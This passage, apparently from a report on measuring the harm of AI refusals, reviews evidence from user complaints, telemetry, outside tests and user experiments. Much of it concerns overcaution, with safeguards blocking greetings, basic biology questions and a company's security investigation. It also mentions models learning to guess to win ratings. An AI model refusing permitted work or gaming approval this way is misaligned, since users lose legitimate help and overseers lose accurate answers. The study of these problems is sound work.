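A signal therefore leads to further work. When a manufacturer learns of a serious side effect that isn't on the drug's label, it must notify the FDA within 15 days and investigate. If the reports suggest a serious risk, the FDA can order the company to run a study or clinical trial.

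Reports about RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine, gave a warning that proved correct. Between September 1998 and July 1999, the US reporting system for vaccines received 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous folding of the bowel, in vaccinated infants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) calculated that 14 to 16 cases would have occurred by chance in the week after vaccination, so the raw count looked unremarkable. But most of the reported cases had begun within a week of a dose, and the CDC knew that many others might have gone unreported. It recommended suspending use of the vaccine while it investigated.

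Investigators then compared 429 infants who had had intussusception with 1,763 who had not. The vaccine, which the manufacturer had already withdrawn, raised the risk about 22-fold between three and 14 days after the first dose. The extra risk was still small, at roughly one case for every 5,000 to 10,000 vaccinated infants. Investigators could not have calculated that figure from the 15 reports.

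Reports can give good reason to suspect a harm that a trial later does not confirm. This happened with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. After reports of suicidal thoughts, hostility and depression, the FDA required its most prominent kind of warning in 2009. It also required a trial, in which researchers randomly assigned about 8,100 smokers to varenicline, another drug, nicotine patches or a placebo. Serious psychiatric problems were not significantly more common with varenicline than with the placebo, even among smokers with a history of mental illness. The FDA removed the warning in 2016 and said the risk was lower than it had suspected.

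The people who reported those symptoms may have described them accurately, but many would have had them without varenicline. Giving up nicotine can itself make people irritable or depressed, and mental illness is more common among smokers than in the general population. Refusals in a crisis pose a similar problem, because a safeguard often acts when a user expresses distress. That user may well be distressed an hour later, whether or not the refusal made things worse. Without a comparison group, more reports would not have settled whether either product caused harm.

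### Fable 5 and basic biology

Some complaints about refusals need much less follow-up, because the user claims only that a safeguard blocked a harmless request. Users were posting examples within a day or two of Fable 5's release in June 2026. *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who wrote that the model flagged the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk. It also lists a bug report about a refusal to help edit a software security specialist's résumé.

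The most thorough complaint came from Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. According to the software site Hyrax (2026), he filed a bug report on 9 June showing that the safeguard had reacted to a bare "hello" in six sessions in a row. He concluded that the classifier was also processing text that his coding tool sent automatically with every message, including the names of his connected data sources. One of those names contained the words "Global Burden of Disease". Anyone could test his explanation by disconnecting the sources and sending "hello" again.

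Anthropic announced at launch that most biology and chemistry requests would go to a weaker model, and that this would frustrate some users. In August, it confirmed that the broad block was deliberate and said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. By then it had retrained the classifier, which led to a large measured drop in biology requests sent to the weaker model.

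The users were therefore right about what had happened and what had caused it. They also reported details missing from the launch announcement, such as the blocked greeting. Anthropic's August post does not mention that fault, so Famulare's diagnosis still rests on his own tests. The admission also does not show how much the blocks harmed anyone. According to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, some users reported sessions that stopped mid-task, which would be more serious than a slightly weaker answer about hay fever.

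Users could report these blocks because they could see them. Fable 5's hidden limits on AI development work came to light through the model's 319-page system card, the document that describes its safety testing. Fortune (2026) traced the backlash to one paragraph in it. In its apology, reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic explained that hidden safeguards had been quicker to release because users can't easily probe them. For the same reason, a lack of complaints about a hidden safeguard is very weak evidence that it does no harm.

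### A blocked security investigation

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a refusal with a clearer practical consequence. In July 2026, the company, which hosts AI models and datasets, was investigating an intrusion into its systems. Its staff tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, but the records contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines. Fortune (2026) later reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable had refused much of the work.

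Hugging Face had to change tools in the middle of an emergency, but it reports no delay or further damage as a result. It says that AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model on its own hardware also kept sensitive data in-house. An organisation without suitable hardware might have fared much worse, but showing that would require evidence from such a case.

Hugging Face has a commercial interest in models that people can download and run, so it isn't a neutral source. But it reported the advantages of the switch along with the problem, and wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

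### What makes an account strong

These cases suggest what to look for in a volunteer's account, and each feature helps to rule out a different error.

| Feature | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| A saved transcript, with the model's name and settings | Faulty memory, or a missing earlier message that explains the refusal |
| The date and time | Blaming the wrong model or policy |
| Repeated attempts with the same result | Mistaking a random fault for a regular one |
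| A consequence that others can trace | Vague or exaggerated harm |
| A comparison with what would have happened otherwise | Blaming the refusal for something that had another cause |

A transcript does not always show why a request was blocked. Famulare's would have shown only a greeting, because the text he thought responsible was invisible in the chat. Screenshots are also easy to edit or crop. Repeating the request helps with both problems, since other people can try it too. It also makes chance a less likely explanation. If the safeguard had reacted to his greeting only half the time, there would have been a 1 in 64 chance of six blocks in a row. Users need to repeat the request quickly, because a provider may change the safeguard within weeks.

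His report is strong evidence of a fault but provides little evidence of the harm it caused. Hugging Face described a consequence that outsiders can trace and provided a partial comparison, since another model completed the work, but it published no transcripts of the refusals. The RedNote post includes no repeated attempts or comparison, and outsiders can't trace what happened to its author.

Volunteers usually find the comparison hardest to provide. In the earlier example, Marta was late for work after a chatbot declined her question about painkillers. She could document the refusal with a transcript and the lateness with a record of when she arrived. To link the two, she would need to show that her bus had run on time and that another chatbot, or the same one a week earlier, had answered the question in seconds.

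Strict standards of evidence can exclude people who were harmed, because people in a crisis rarely save transcripts, and those who do may not want strangers to read them. A researcher bound by confidentiality could check the conversations and publish only a summary. Duchesne and Xu could have asked the 199 people who reported losing necessary support to share their conversations on these terms. Twenty verified accounts would have been better evidence of serious harm than the 47.3% figure.

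## Usage logs and outside tests: how often refusals happen

The company that runs a chatbot can count how often a safeguard interrupts people by using telemetry, the usage records a service collects automatically. Even twenty verified accounts from users would not show this. Telemetry covers people who have no complaint and people who never saw a survey link, so it avoids the difference in response rates that may have inflated the GPT-4o survey's percentages.

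### What a service records

For each request, a log can record the time, the model the user selected, the model that answered and any safeguard the request triggered. Linking the log to account records can also show whether the user reworded a blocked question a minute later, switched models manually or cancelled a subscription the following week. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began requiring 30-day storage of business customers' traffic on its most capable models, partly to help find and reduce false positives.

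The rate of these events depends on the unit used to measure it. Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions, but a session can be a single question or a whole day's work. *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that 5% is comfortable for question and answer but "a different number" for an eight-hour autonomous job. If each request had a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering a safeguard, a session of 50 requests would have a 4.9% chance of at least one interruption, and a session of 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance. Real blocks cluster around certain subjects, so the risk doesn't rise this predictably with session length, but long jobs are still more likely to be interrupted than short chats.

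Retries also complicate the count. A user who is blocked on five wordings of the same question adds five to a count of blocked requests, but only one to a count of affected sessions or users.

### Four rates from one day's log

A log shows that a safeguard acted, but not whether it should have. To calculate a false-positive rate, a company takes a sample of requests, including ones the safeguard allowed, and has people or another AI model label each as harmless or harmful. It then divides the number of harmless requests the safeguard blocked by the total number of harmless requests in the sample. The result depends heavily on which harmless requests the sample includes.

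Suppose a service receives a million requests in a day, and 10,000 of them are about biology. Of the biology requests, 9,900 are harmless and 100 are harmful. A broad filter blocks all 100 harmful requests and 9,405 of the harmless ones. The requests on other topics are all harmless, and the filter blocks none of them.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all traffic blocked | 9,505 / 1,000,000 | 0.95% |
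| Share of all harmless requests blocked | 9,405 / 999,900 | 0.94% |
| Share of harmless biology requests blocked | 9,405 / 9,900 | 95% |
| Share of blocks that stopped a harmless request | 9,405 / 9,505 | 99% |

The first and third rates differ a hundredfold because only one request in a hundred is about biology. The company could therefore be right that its filter affects under 1% of traffic even if a biology teacher truthfully says in a survey that it blocks nearly everything they ask.

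The share of blocks that are mistakes can be high even for an accurate filter when harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. If the filter blocked all 100 harmful biology requests and only 1% of the 9,900 harmless ones, it would block 99 harmless requests, and about half of its blocks would be mistakes. Reviewing only blocked requests can therefore make an accurate filter look inaccurate.

### Fable 5's safeguards from June to November 2026

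Fable 5 is a real example of the same contrast. In one announcement, Anthropic published the figure of under 5% of sessions and said that most biology and chemistry requests would go to a weaker model. Both statements can be true if few sessions involve those subjects.

The 5% figure was also out of date by July. Anthropic published it on launch day, 9 June, so it came from early data. Three days later, US export controls led the company to suspend the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the model returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

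Anthropic changed the biology filter on 7 August, after rewriting the rules for what the classifier blocks, consulting experts inside and outside the company, and retraining the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

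A relative cut doesn't show how many blocks remain. Anthropic blocked "almost all" biology queries at launch. If that meant 95 in every 100, an 85% cut would leave about 14 blocked. The 85% figure is also an average across products, so users of the chat app and the coding tool may have seen quite different improvements.

The average can also hide a group that gained nothing. Suppose that 500 of the 9,900 harmless biology requests in the earlier example came from chemists doing dual-use work, and that the filter blocked all 500. An 85% cut would reduce the day's 9,505 blocks to about 1,426. If the filter still blocked the 100 harmful requests and the chemists' 500, the remaining 826 blocks would fall on the other 9,400 harmless requests. The block rate for students and patients would drop from 95% to 9%, while the chemists' rate stayed at 100%. A survey taken after the update could still accurately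 find that all the chemists were frustrated.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users. The 85% figure most likely refers to the August improvement, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new model says it has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Counting it as a second 85% cut would imply that about 98% of the original fallbacks had gone, which is probably wrong.

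The 60% figure applied to users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Kelly, writing on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, quotes Anthropic as promising them "an average of around 60% fewer interventions per session", but then describes this as 60% fewer false positives, which is a different quantity. If 20 of every 100 earlier interventions had been correct and the new safeguard kept all 20, a fall to 40 interventions would reduce false positives from 80 to 20, a 75% drop.

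Some of the reduction came from a rule change. Anthropic began letting Fable 5.1 look for security flaws in source code, which defenders often need to do, but kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, where it is more often an attacker's technique. Fewer interventions can therefore mean that a provider permits more, its classifier makes fewer mistakes, or both.

As of November, the safeguards still sent "many queries" on biology and cybersecurity to less capable models, according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the next version. Flagged biology requests generally go to Opus 5 and flagged cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Security teams and life scientists can apply for looser safeguards. "Many" isn't a rate, so it can't be compared with either the 5% or the 85%.

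### Who decides that a request was harmless

Anthropic also reported that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The test covered 16 policy areas in seven languages, and Anthropic ran it without the extra safeguards that operate when customers use the model. The 0.01% therefore counts only refusals by the model itself, which accounted for almost none of Fable 5's biology blocks. Anthropic states clearly that the safeguards were off, but quoting the figure without that condition would badly understate how often users were blocked.

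Anthropic ran the same tests again with the standing instructions it gives the model in its consumer app. For Fable 5.1, refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 0.34%, while the share of harmful requests that it handled safely rose from 94.67% to 99.53%. Among 10,000 sensitive requests of which 100 were harmful, the model with these instructions would refuse about 34 more harmless requests and safely handle about five more harmful ones. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on what those five users were trying to do.

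Anthropic used a different method to estimate the cybersecurity classifier's false positives. It sampled users' cybersecurity conversations with two older models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones. It then measured how many of these each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked far fewer than Fable 5's, but more than those on Opus 5 and Sonnet 5.

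Using older models' traffic was sensible, because people who know what Fable blocks may have stopped asking for it. But the grader applied Anthropic's policy. A security researcher examining a compiled program for honest reasons would violate that policy, so the grader would not count blocking the researcher as an error.

Anthropic's definition of an error has varied as well. In August it counted very low-risk requests inside its deliberate safety margin as false positives. The September system card describes false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". Read literally, that excludes harmless requests that Anthropic meant to block as a precaution. A provider could lower its reported false-positive rate by switching from the first definition to the second, without unblocking any requests. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this to improve its numbers, but an outsider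 comparing the two documents could easily mistake one quantity for the other.

Providers have a conflict of interest because they run the safeguards, label the mistakes and choose which results to publish. Axios presented the September changes as part of an effort to keep customers, when many people expected Anthropic to file for a stock market listing. A small number of false positives would help with both the customers and the listing. But the company also had a reason to look strict. The June export controls followed a report that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic responded by blocking more.

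These pressures make some of Anthropic's statements more credible than others. Its admission that it knowingly blocked harmless requests is strong evidence, because saying so could only annoy customers. Its choice to count by session deserves more suspicion, as does OpenAI's undefined figure of 0.1% for the share of users still choosing GPT-4o. If the companies published block rates by subject and product, along with their labelling rules, readers could pick the denominator that fits their question.

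### Testing Fable 5 from outside

Outsiders can't recalculate a provider's figures because the traffic is private, but they can send their own requests and count the refusals. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate session, with a request for only the letter of the answer. The testers then repeated the test with Opus 4.8.

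| Subject | Blocked by Fable 5's safeguard |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Fable 5's safeguard blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. The older Opus 4.8 answered them all. Both models received the same questions through the same software, so a fault in the test set-up is unlikely to explain the difference. The testers published their questions and code so that others could repeat the work.

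They concluded that the safeguard was harder on introductory biology than on virology, but that conclusion is shaky because each subject had only 15 questions. A gap of 15 to 11 would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the true rates were equal. The evidence that the filter affected many ordinary coursework questions is much stronger, and it agrees with Anthropic's own account of the launch.

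The 36% figure, by contrast, mostly reflects the testers' choice of subjects. If 97% of requests resembled the mathematics, philosophy and econometrics questions, and 1% each resembled high-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine, the same filter would block about 2% of requests. The testers warn that their rates describe one configuration at one moment.

The clean result for computer security is also limited in scope. The testers suggest that the cybersecurity classifier may flag operational work but not textbook concepts. Requests from people defending real systems would test this better. Earlier models refused 12.2% of 2,390 prompts from a cyber-defence competition, but companies have since replaced those models, so the figure doesn't show how often current models refuse.

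Companies that rank AI models ran into the safeguards by accident. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. Evaluators who used the programming interface also had to decide whether a blocked task counted as a failure. Fable 5 had therefore acquired several very different refusal figures:

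| Figure for Fable 5 | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | Refusals by the model alone, with the extra safeguards off | Harmless prompts on sensitive subjects |
| Under 5% | Sessions with at least one safeguard trigger | All sessions in early data |
| About 8% | Tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 | Artificial Analysis's index |
| 36% | Blocked questions | 120 exam questions, half of them on biology, chemistry or medicine |
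| 100% | Blocked questions | 15 high-school biology questions |

None of these contradicts another, and a campaigner or a company could quote whichever suited its case.

A few comparisons measure how much the safeguards reduce the work that gets finished. Anthropic sells the same underlying model under two names, Fable with strict safeguards and Mythos with looser ones, so the gap between their scores gives a rough estimate of the safeguards' effect. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) points out a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. On a related test of scientific work, Anthropic later reported 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The tests differ, so the smaller gap doesn't prove that the newer safeguards interfere less. But either gap is a better measure of how much false positives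 hurt performance than a count of blocks, because a block doesn't lower the score if the weaker model handles the request equally well.

### Watching for changes over time

A single test soon goes out of date, and users who complain that a chatbot has become stricter are relying on memory. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that addresses this by repeating the same prompts every two weeks. It draws on 421 topics, most from Pew Research Center's list of research subjects and 20 from research on Chinese censorship. The researchers matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, and the system asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to "repeat after me" the text of each page.

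Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, depending on the model. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics, consistent with OpenAI's stated aim of reducing refusals. The system also detected unannounced changes. GPT-4.1 began refusing much more material about Israel in August 2025, and GPT-5 began refusing material about medication abortion in early September. Dai and colleagues noted political events that coincided with both changes, but their data can't show whether the events caused them.

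Many of the refusals may have had little to do with the subject. In GPT-4.1's first round, the stated reason for 103 of the 166 refusals was the length of the text. If that round covered every page, the refusal rate was 5.3% with those cases included and 2.0% without them. From mid-August, the researchers shortened such texts, tried again, and counted only the refusals that persisted. They left out replies that failed to repeat the text but did not explicitly refuse, so the rates miss soft refusals.

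People seldom ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia article, so 1.2% to 3.9% is a poor estimate of how often real users encounter refusals. Repeating the same prompts over time matters more than the rate itself, because a sudden rise must then come from the model, its safeguards or chance, not a change in what people ask. AI Watchman did not include GPT-4o, but a similar monitor running on that model from the spring of 2025 could have tested the survey respondents' complaint that the rules had tightened since August.

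### Why the lowest refusal rate isn't the best

Outside tests can rank models by how often they refuse, but the model that refuses least does not necessarily harm users least. In May 2026, researchers gave 19 leading models the same 141 biology prompts, in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set posed the same task and differed only in the risk of the biology, which was benign, borderline or dual-use. Refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

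To see which models were discriminating and which were merely strict or lax, the researchers used Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing:

J = share of risky prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

A model that refuses half of the risky prompts and half of the harmless ones scores 0. A model that refuses 90% of the risky prompts and 10% of the harmless ones scores 0.8. If a test contains equal numbers of risky and harmless prompts, both models have a refusal rate of 50%, even though only the second refuses risky prompts more often than harmless ones.

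Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching dual-use prompts. Nine of the 18 models examined for partial answers tended to hedge on dual-use prompts and then help anyway. These responses count as full compliance when only refusals are tallied.

J gives equal weight to refusing a harmless question and answering a dangerous one, which few people would do if the danger were a biological weapon. These prompts, including the dual-use ones, represented legitimate research, so a model scores higher for refusing a chemist who has a good reason to ask. J is useful for comparing safeguards once people agree on what a safeguard should stop, and frustrated scientists who answer a survey are partly disputing that.

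### Lost work, unasked questions and departures

Neither logs nor outside tests show what a refusal led to. In the 120-question test, each block appeared in Claude Code as an error, and the testers warned that one error could halt a larger job involving several AI agents. A log could therefore record a single block without showing that it stopped a job that had been running all night.

A filter can also look better than it is when users stop asking questions it would block. Suppose users send 1,000 biology questions in a filter's first week and it blocks 950. A month later, most of those users have given up on the subject, so the filter receives only 100 biology questions and blocks 95. The number of blocks has fallen by 90%, though the filter hasn't changed. A company that tracked only the number of blocks, or their share of all traffic, would mistake this for an improvement. The share of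 biology questions blocked would still be 95%, which is another reason to report rates by subject.

Loosening a filter may raise the number of blocks even as each person's chance of being blocked falls. This can happen if people hear that Fable now answers health questions and start asking more of them.

Records can show that subscribers left, but not why. A rise in cancellations in July 2026 could have come from frustration with blocked requests, but Anthropic had also withdrawn Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of the export controls, and from 8 July it charged many subscribers extra to use the model. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of the safeguards. His account is second-hand, and his business may benefit when customers spread their work across several providers. Since he gave the safeguards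 as only part of the reason, it is also unclear how many users would have stayed if the blocks had stopped.

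## Experiments and paired comparisons: what a refusal does to users' judgments

Usage records can't show whether a subscriber who cancelled would have stayed if a safeguard hadn't blocked her request. Researchers can answer that kind of question with an experiment that assigns refusals at random.

Safeguards often act on people who are already distressed, so refused users may feel worse the next day whatever the chatbot replied. Suppose researchers take 2,000 distressed users and toss a coin for each to decide whether the chatbot refuses or answers. The two groups will be about equally distressed beforehand and alike, on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure. If the refused group feels worse the next day by more than chance would explain, the refusal is the cause.

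All 2,000 people might be volunteers. This matters less than in a survey of prevalence, because the researchers are comparing volunteers with other volunteers. But a refusal might have a stronger or weaker effect on people who never volunteer.

Only some studies of refusals are true experiments, in which researchers randomly assign who sees a refusal. In a paired comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The best-known website for such comparisons chooses the two models at random, but whether either one refuses depends on the model and the prompt.

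### Votes in Chatbot Arena

That website is Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 single-prompt contests. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which labelled 88% of test replies correctly. The classifier separated ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or propriety, from technical refusals, which cite a lack of information or ability.

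| Reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Answer with an ethical warning | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ties were common, which is why even normal answers won only 36% of the time. Ethical refusals won 8% of their contests and lost about half, with the rest tied. They won only 4% of contests against normal answers, compared with 13% for technical refusals and 27% for answers that came with an ethical warning. Visitors therefore seem to have objected much more to getting no answer than to getting an ethical warning with one.

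Pasch suggests that people dislike ethical refusals more than technical ones because an ethical refusal seems like a judgment on them. The votes also fit another explanation, which is that ethical refusals may have competed against better answers. If someone asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, a model that gives a figure has probably made it up, so the refusal has a weak competitor. If someone asks how to cheat in a video game, a model that explains how has probably given them what they wanted, so the refusal has a stronger one.

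After Pasch also adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and how closely they matched the prompt, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21. The 37-point drop is slightly larger than the normal answer's win rate, which can happen when a linear model is fitted to percentages. The order of the two effects is therefore more trustworthy than their exact sizes.

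These results support the fairly narrow conclusion that people who see a refusal next to an answer usually prefer the answer. Someone using ChatGPT outside a study doesn't see what another model would have written, so the same refusal may bother them less.

Chatbot Arena's visitors selected themselves, as Pasch acknowledges, but unlike the GPT-4o survey's respondents, they came to compare chatbots, and most couldn't have known that a refusal was coming. They are therefore unlikely to have taken part because of a grievance about refusals. But some probably came to test the models' limits, and they may have sent more provocative prompts than ordinary users do.

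### When the prompt is sensitive

Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags potentially unsafe text. The tool flagged 796 of the 2,655 prompts. The other 70% included jokes and questions about cheating in games.

Refusals won 11% of contests on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones. The difference in losses was larger, with refusals losing 43% on flagged prompts and 55% on unflagged ones. Refusals did best on prompts that the tool marked as hateful or illicit, where they won 15% to 17%. They won only 5% on sexual or violent prompts. The paper gives identical win, loss and tie rates for those last two categories, which may be a copying error.

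Pasch concludes that users accept a refusal more readily when the reason for it is clear. This is plausible, but both models probably also refused flagged prompts more often. Users are likely to judge two refusals a tie, and more ties would mean fewer losses even if users were no more accepting of refusals. Refusals of flagged prompts still lost about four times as often as they won.

Longer ethical refusals also won more often, by about nine percentage points for each standard deviation of length. A longer refusal may give reasons or suggest an alternative, but Pasch measured only its length and its similarity to the prompt, so the votes don't show whether people liked the reasons or the alternatives.

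### Refusals and competition between models

Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from the same website to study how refusals affect competition. They built a discrete choice model, which uses people's choices to estimate how much they value each feature of the options. It covers both whether a user sends a risky prompt and which AI model the user thinks replied best, given that some may refuse.

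In a simple model of this kind, each reply has a score, and the chance that a user prefers reply A to reply B depends on the difference:

chance of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(B's score − A's score))

Suppose a company's proprietary model scores one point higher than a free open-source model, so users prefer it 73% of the time. If only the proprietary model refuses a risky prompt, and the refusal lowers its score by three points, users will prefer it 12% of the time. If a new rule makes both models refuse, both scores fall by three points and users will again prefer the proprietary model 73% of the time.

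Kireyev and Vitorino found that proprietary models gave better replies and had larger market shares, but also refused more often. This strictness let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could therefore concentrate the market further in favour of proprietary models.

The model shows how refusals could push people towards tools with weaker safeguards, and suggests that people sending risky prompts would be the most likely to move. But it relies on votes, and voting is free and takes little effort. A subscriber who leaves ChatGPT has to learn another product and may have to pay for it, so fewer people may switch than the votes imply.

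### Refusals chosen by researchers

Zheng and colleagues decided which replies in their experiment would be refusals. They recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific and had each rate eight prepared exchanges, which gave 3,840 ratings. In four exchanges, the chatbot answered in full. In the other four, it declined in different ways: flatly, with reasons, by redirecting the user to something safer, and through partial compliance, where it replied vaguely without saying that it was refusing. The researchers varied which type of refusal went with which subject, so that an easy subject wouldn't favour one type.

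The averages below are on scales from 1 to 7.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Frustration | Willingness to use the chatbot again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 5.5 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| Refusal with reasons | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Redirection | 2.8 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Flat refusal | 2.1 | 5.2 | 2.5 |

A flat refusal lowered satisfaction by 3.45 points compared with a full answer, while partial compliance lowered it by 1.41. The negative effect of partial compliance was less than half that of a flat refusal on all seven measures, which also included helpfulness, ethical appropriateness, transparency and feeling disturbed. Because the researchers controlled which replies participants saw, this is good evidence that the type of reply caused the difference in ratings.

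The study is weaker evidence that partial compliance is better for users. Participants rated the vague reply 4.41 for transparency, slightly higher than the 4.25 they gave a refusal that stated its reasons. Some of them presumably didn't notice that the chatbot had withheld information. A user who mistakes a vague answer for the best one available may stop looking, whereas a flat refusal would show her that she needs another source.

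The experiment also assigned participants motives. With the same question about high-return investments, they could be asked to imagine being a financial adviser preparing a seminar or a fraudster luring people into a Ponzi scheme. Whether the motive was benign or malicious explained almost none of the variation in satisfaction. Motives may hardly matter, or participants may have ignored the ones they were given. Zheng and colleagues say they could not check whether people stayed in role.

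Even participants who tried hard to stay in role had little to lose. The questions included "How do vaccines work?" and one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Participants were only playing roles, such as a nutritionist or a fraudster, so a refusal didn't make them miss a deadline or lose money. The experiment could therefore easily underestimate how upset a person would be if a chatbot refused to help in a crisis.

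It could also overestimate frustration, because each exchange ended after one reply. In ordinary use, someone can reword the question, explain why they are asking, or try another chatbot. If the second attempt works, the refusal may have delayed them by only ten seconds. Participants rated each reply immediately, before they could try again or reconsider.

### Preferring a false answer

Pasch measured which replies people liked, as did Zheng and colleagues, but neither study measured whether the replies were true. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (September 2026), Nahar, Lee and colleagues compared refusals with true answers and with false answers that they had prepared. The 599 participants, also recruited through Prolific, each saw replies to 18 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance.

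One of the five groups saw no refusals. Two groups saw two refusals among their 18 replies, and the other two saw four. Within each pair, one group got only "I'm unable to answer that question", while the other also got a reason, such as conflicting information. The researchers rotated the replies so that different people saw the same question with a true answer, a false answer or a refusal.

In all four groups that saw refusals, people were most satisfied with true answers, then with false answers, and least satisfied with refusals. Unexplained refusals averaged about 1.2 on a five-point scale. False answers scored roughly a point and a half higher than refusals, and true answers about three quarters of a point higher than false ones.

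Participants could partly tell which answers were false, rating them 0.82 points lower for accuracy than true answers, again on a five-point scale. But false answers still averaged about 3.1, so many people at least half believed them. The study therefore shows that participants gave higher marks to a doubtful answer than to an admission that the system couldn't answer, not that people knowingly prefer falsehoods. Participants did not rate the accuracy of refusals, since a refusal contains no claim to check.

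When refusals were rare, giving a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. When refusals were frequent, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. Comparisons between groups, like this one, are slightly weaker evidence here than in a fully randomised trial, because software assigned people to balance age, education and other traits, and chose at random only when groups were tied. The main result is less affected because people in the refusal groups rated all three types of reply.

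Participants gave refusals low marks, but after the 18 questions the five groups gave the system similar overall ratings on trust, competence and willingness to use it again. In the GPT-4o survey, by contrast, nearly all current users reported reduced trust, but the situations were very different. Nahar and colleagues' participants spent about 17 minutes with an unfamiliar system that sometimes said it couldn't answer. The survey's respondents had often relied on GPT-4o for months, and the router had overridden their choice of model.

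### Why dissatisfaction is not harm

Users' preference for false answers shows why a study of harm can't measure only satisfaction. Suppose the chatbot had answered Marta's question about her father's painkiller and confidently told her that two hours between doses was enough, when the leaflet said six. She would have caught her bus and given the reply the highest rating, and her father would have taken too much medicine. In a survey that used satisfaction to measure harm, the false answer would appear to have served her better than the refusal.

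A refusal that works as intended can also cause dissatisfaction. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, a flat refusal lowered satisfaction by about 0.6 points more when the participant had a malicious motive than when the motive was benign. If we measured harm by dissatisfaction, we would count the fraudster as more badly harmed than the adviser preparing a seminar, and we would leave out the investors whose savings the refusal protected.

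Nahar and colleagues similarly conclude that "user dissatisfaction alone is not sufficient evidence to relax a system's refusal policy." They also warn that, because developers often train models on people's ratings, a model could learn to guess rather than admit ignorance if guessing earns more approval.

The people who would most welcome fewer refusals may also be the easiest to mislead. Participants with a strong need for definite answers, which the researchers measured with a short questionnaire, rated the system that never refused 0.41 points higher than the systems that did. They were also worse at telling true answers from false ones.

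The refusals in this study came from a lack of reliable information, not from a safety rule. Without a safety refusal, the user would often get a correct answer, which for a harmless question about hay fever is clearly better. But that conclusion depends on how the answer would have affected the user, which a satisfaction rating doesn't measure.

Frustration is still bad for the person who feels it. It may also lead to more harm if people give up on a task or leave the service, so some researchers have looked at what users do after a refusal.

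### What users do next

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied the effect of refusals without having to refuse any requests. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may answer a prompt in one chat and refuse it in another. Kireyev used public chat logs to compare how often users sent another message after each outcome. Some comparisons matched near-identical prompts, while others used the whole sample and adjusted statistically for what each prompt said and how risky it was.

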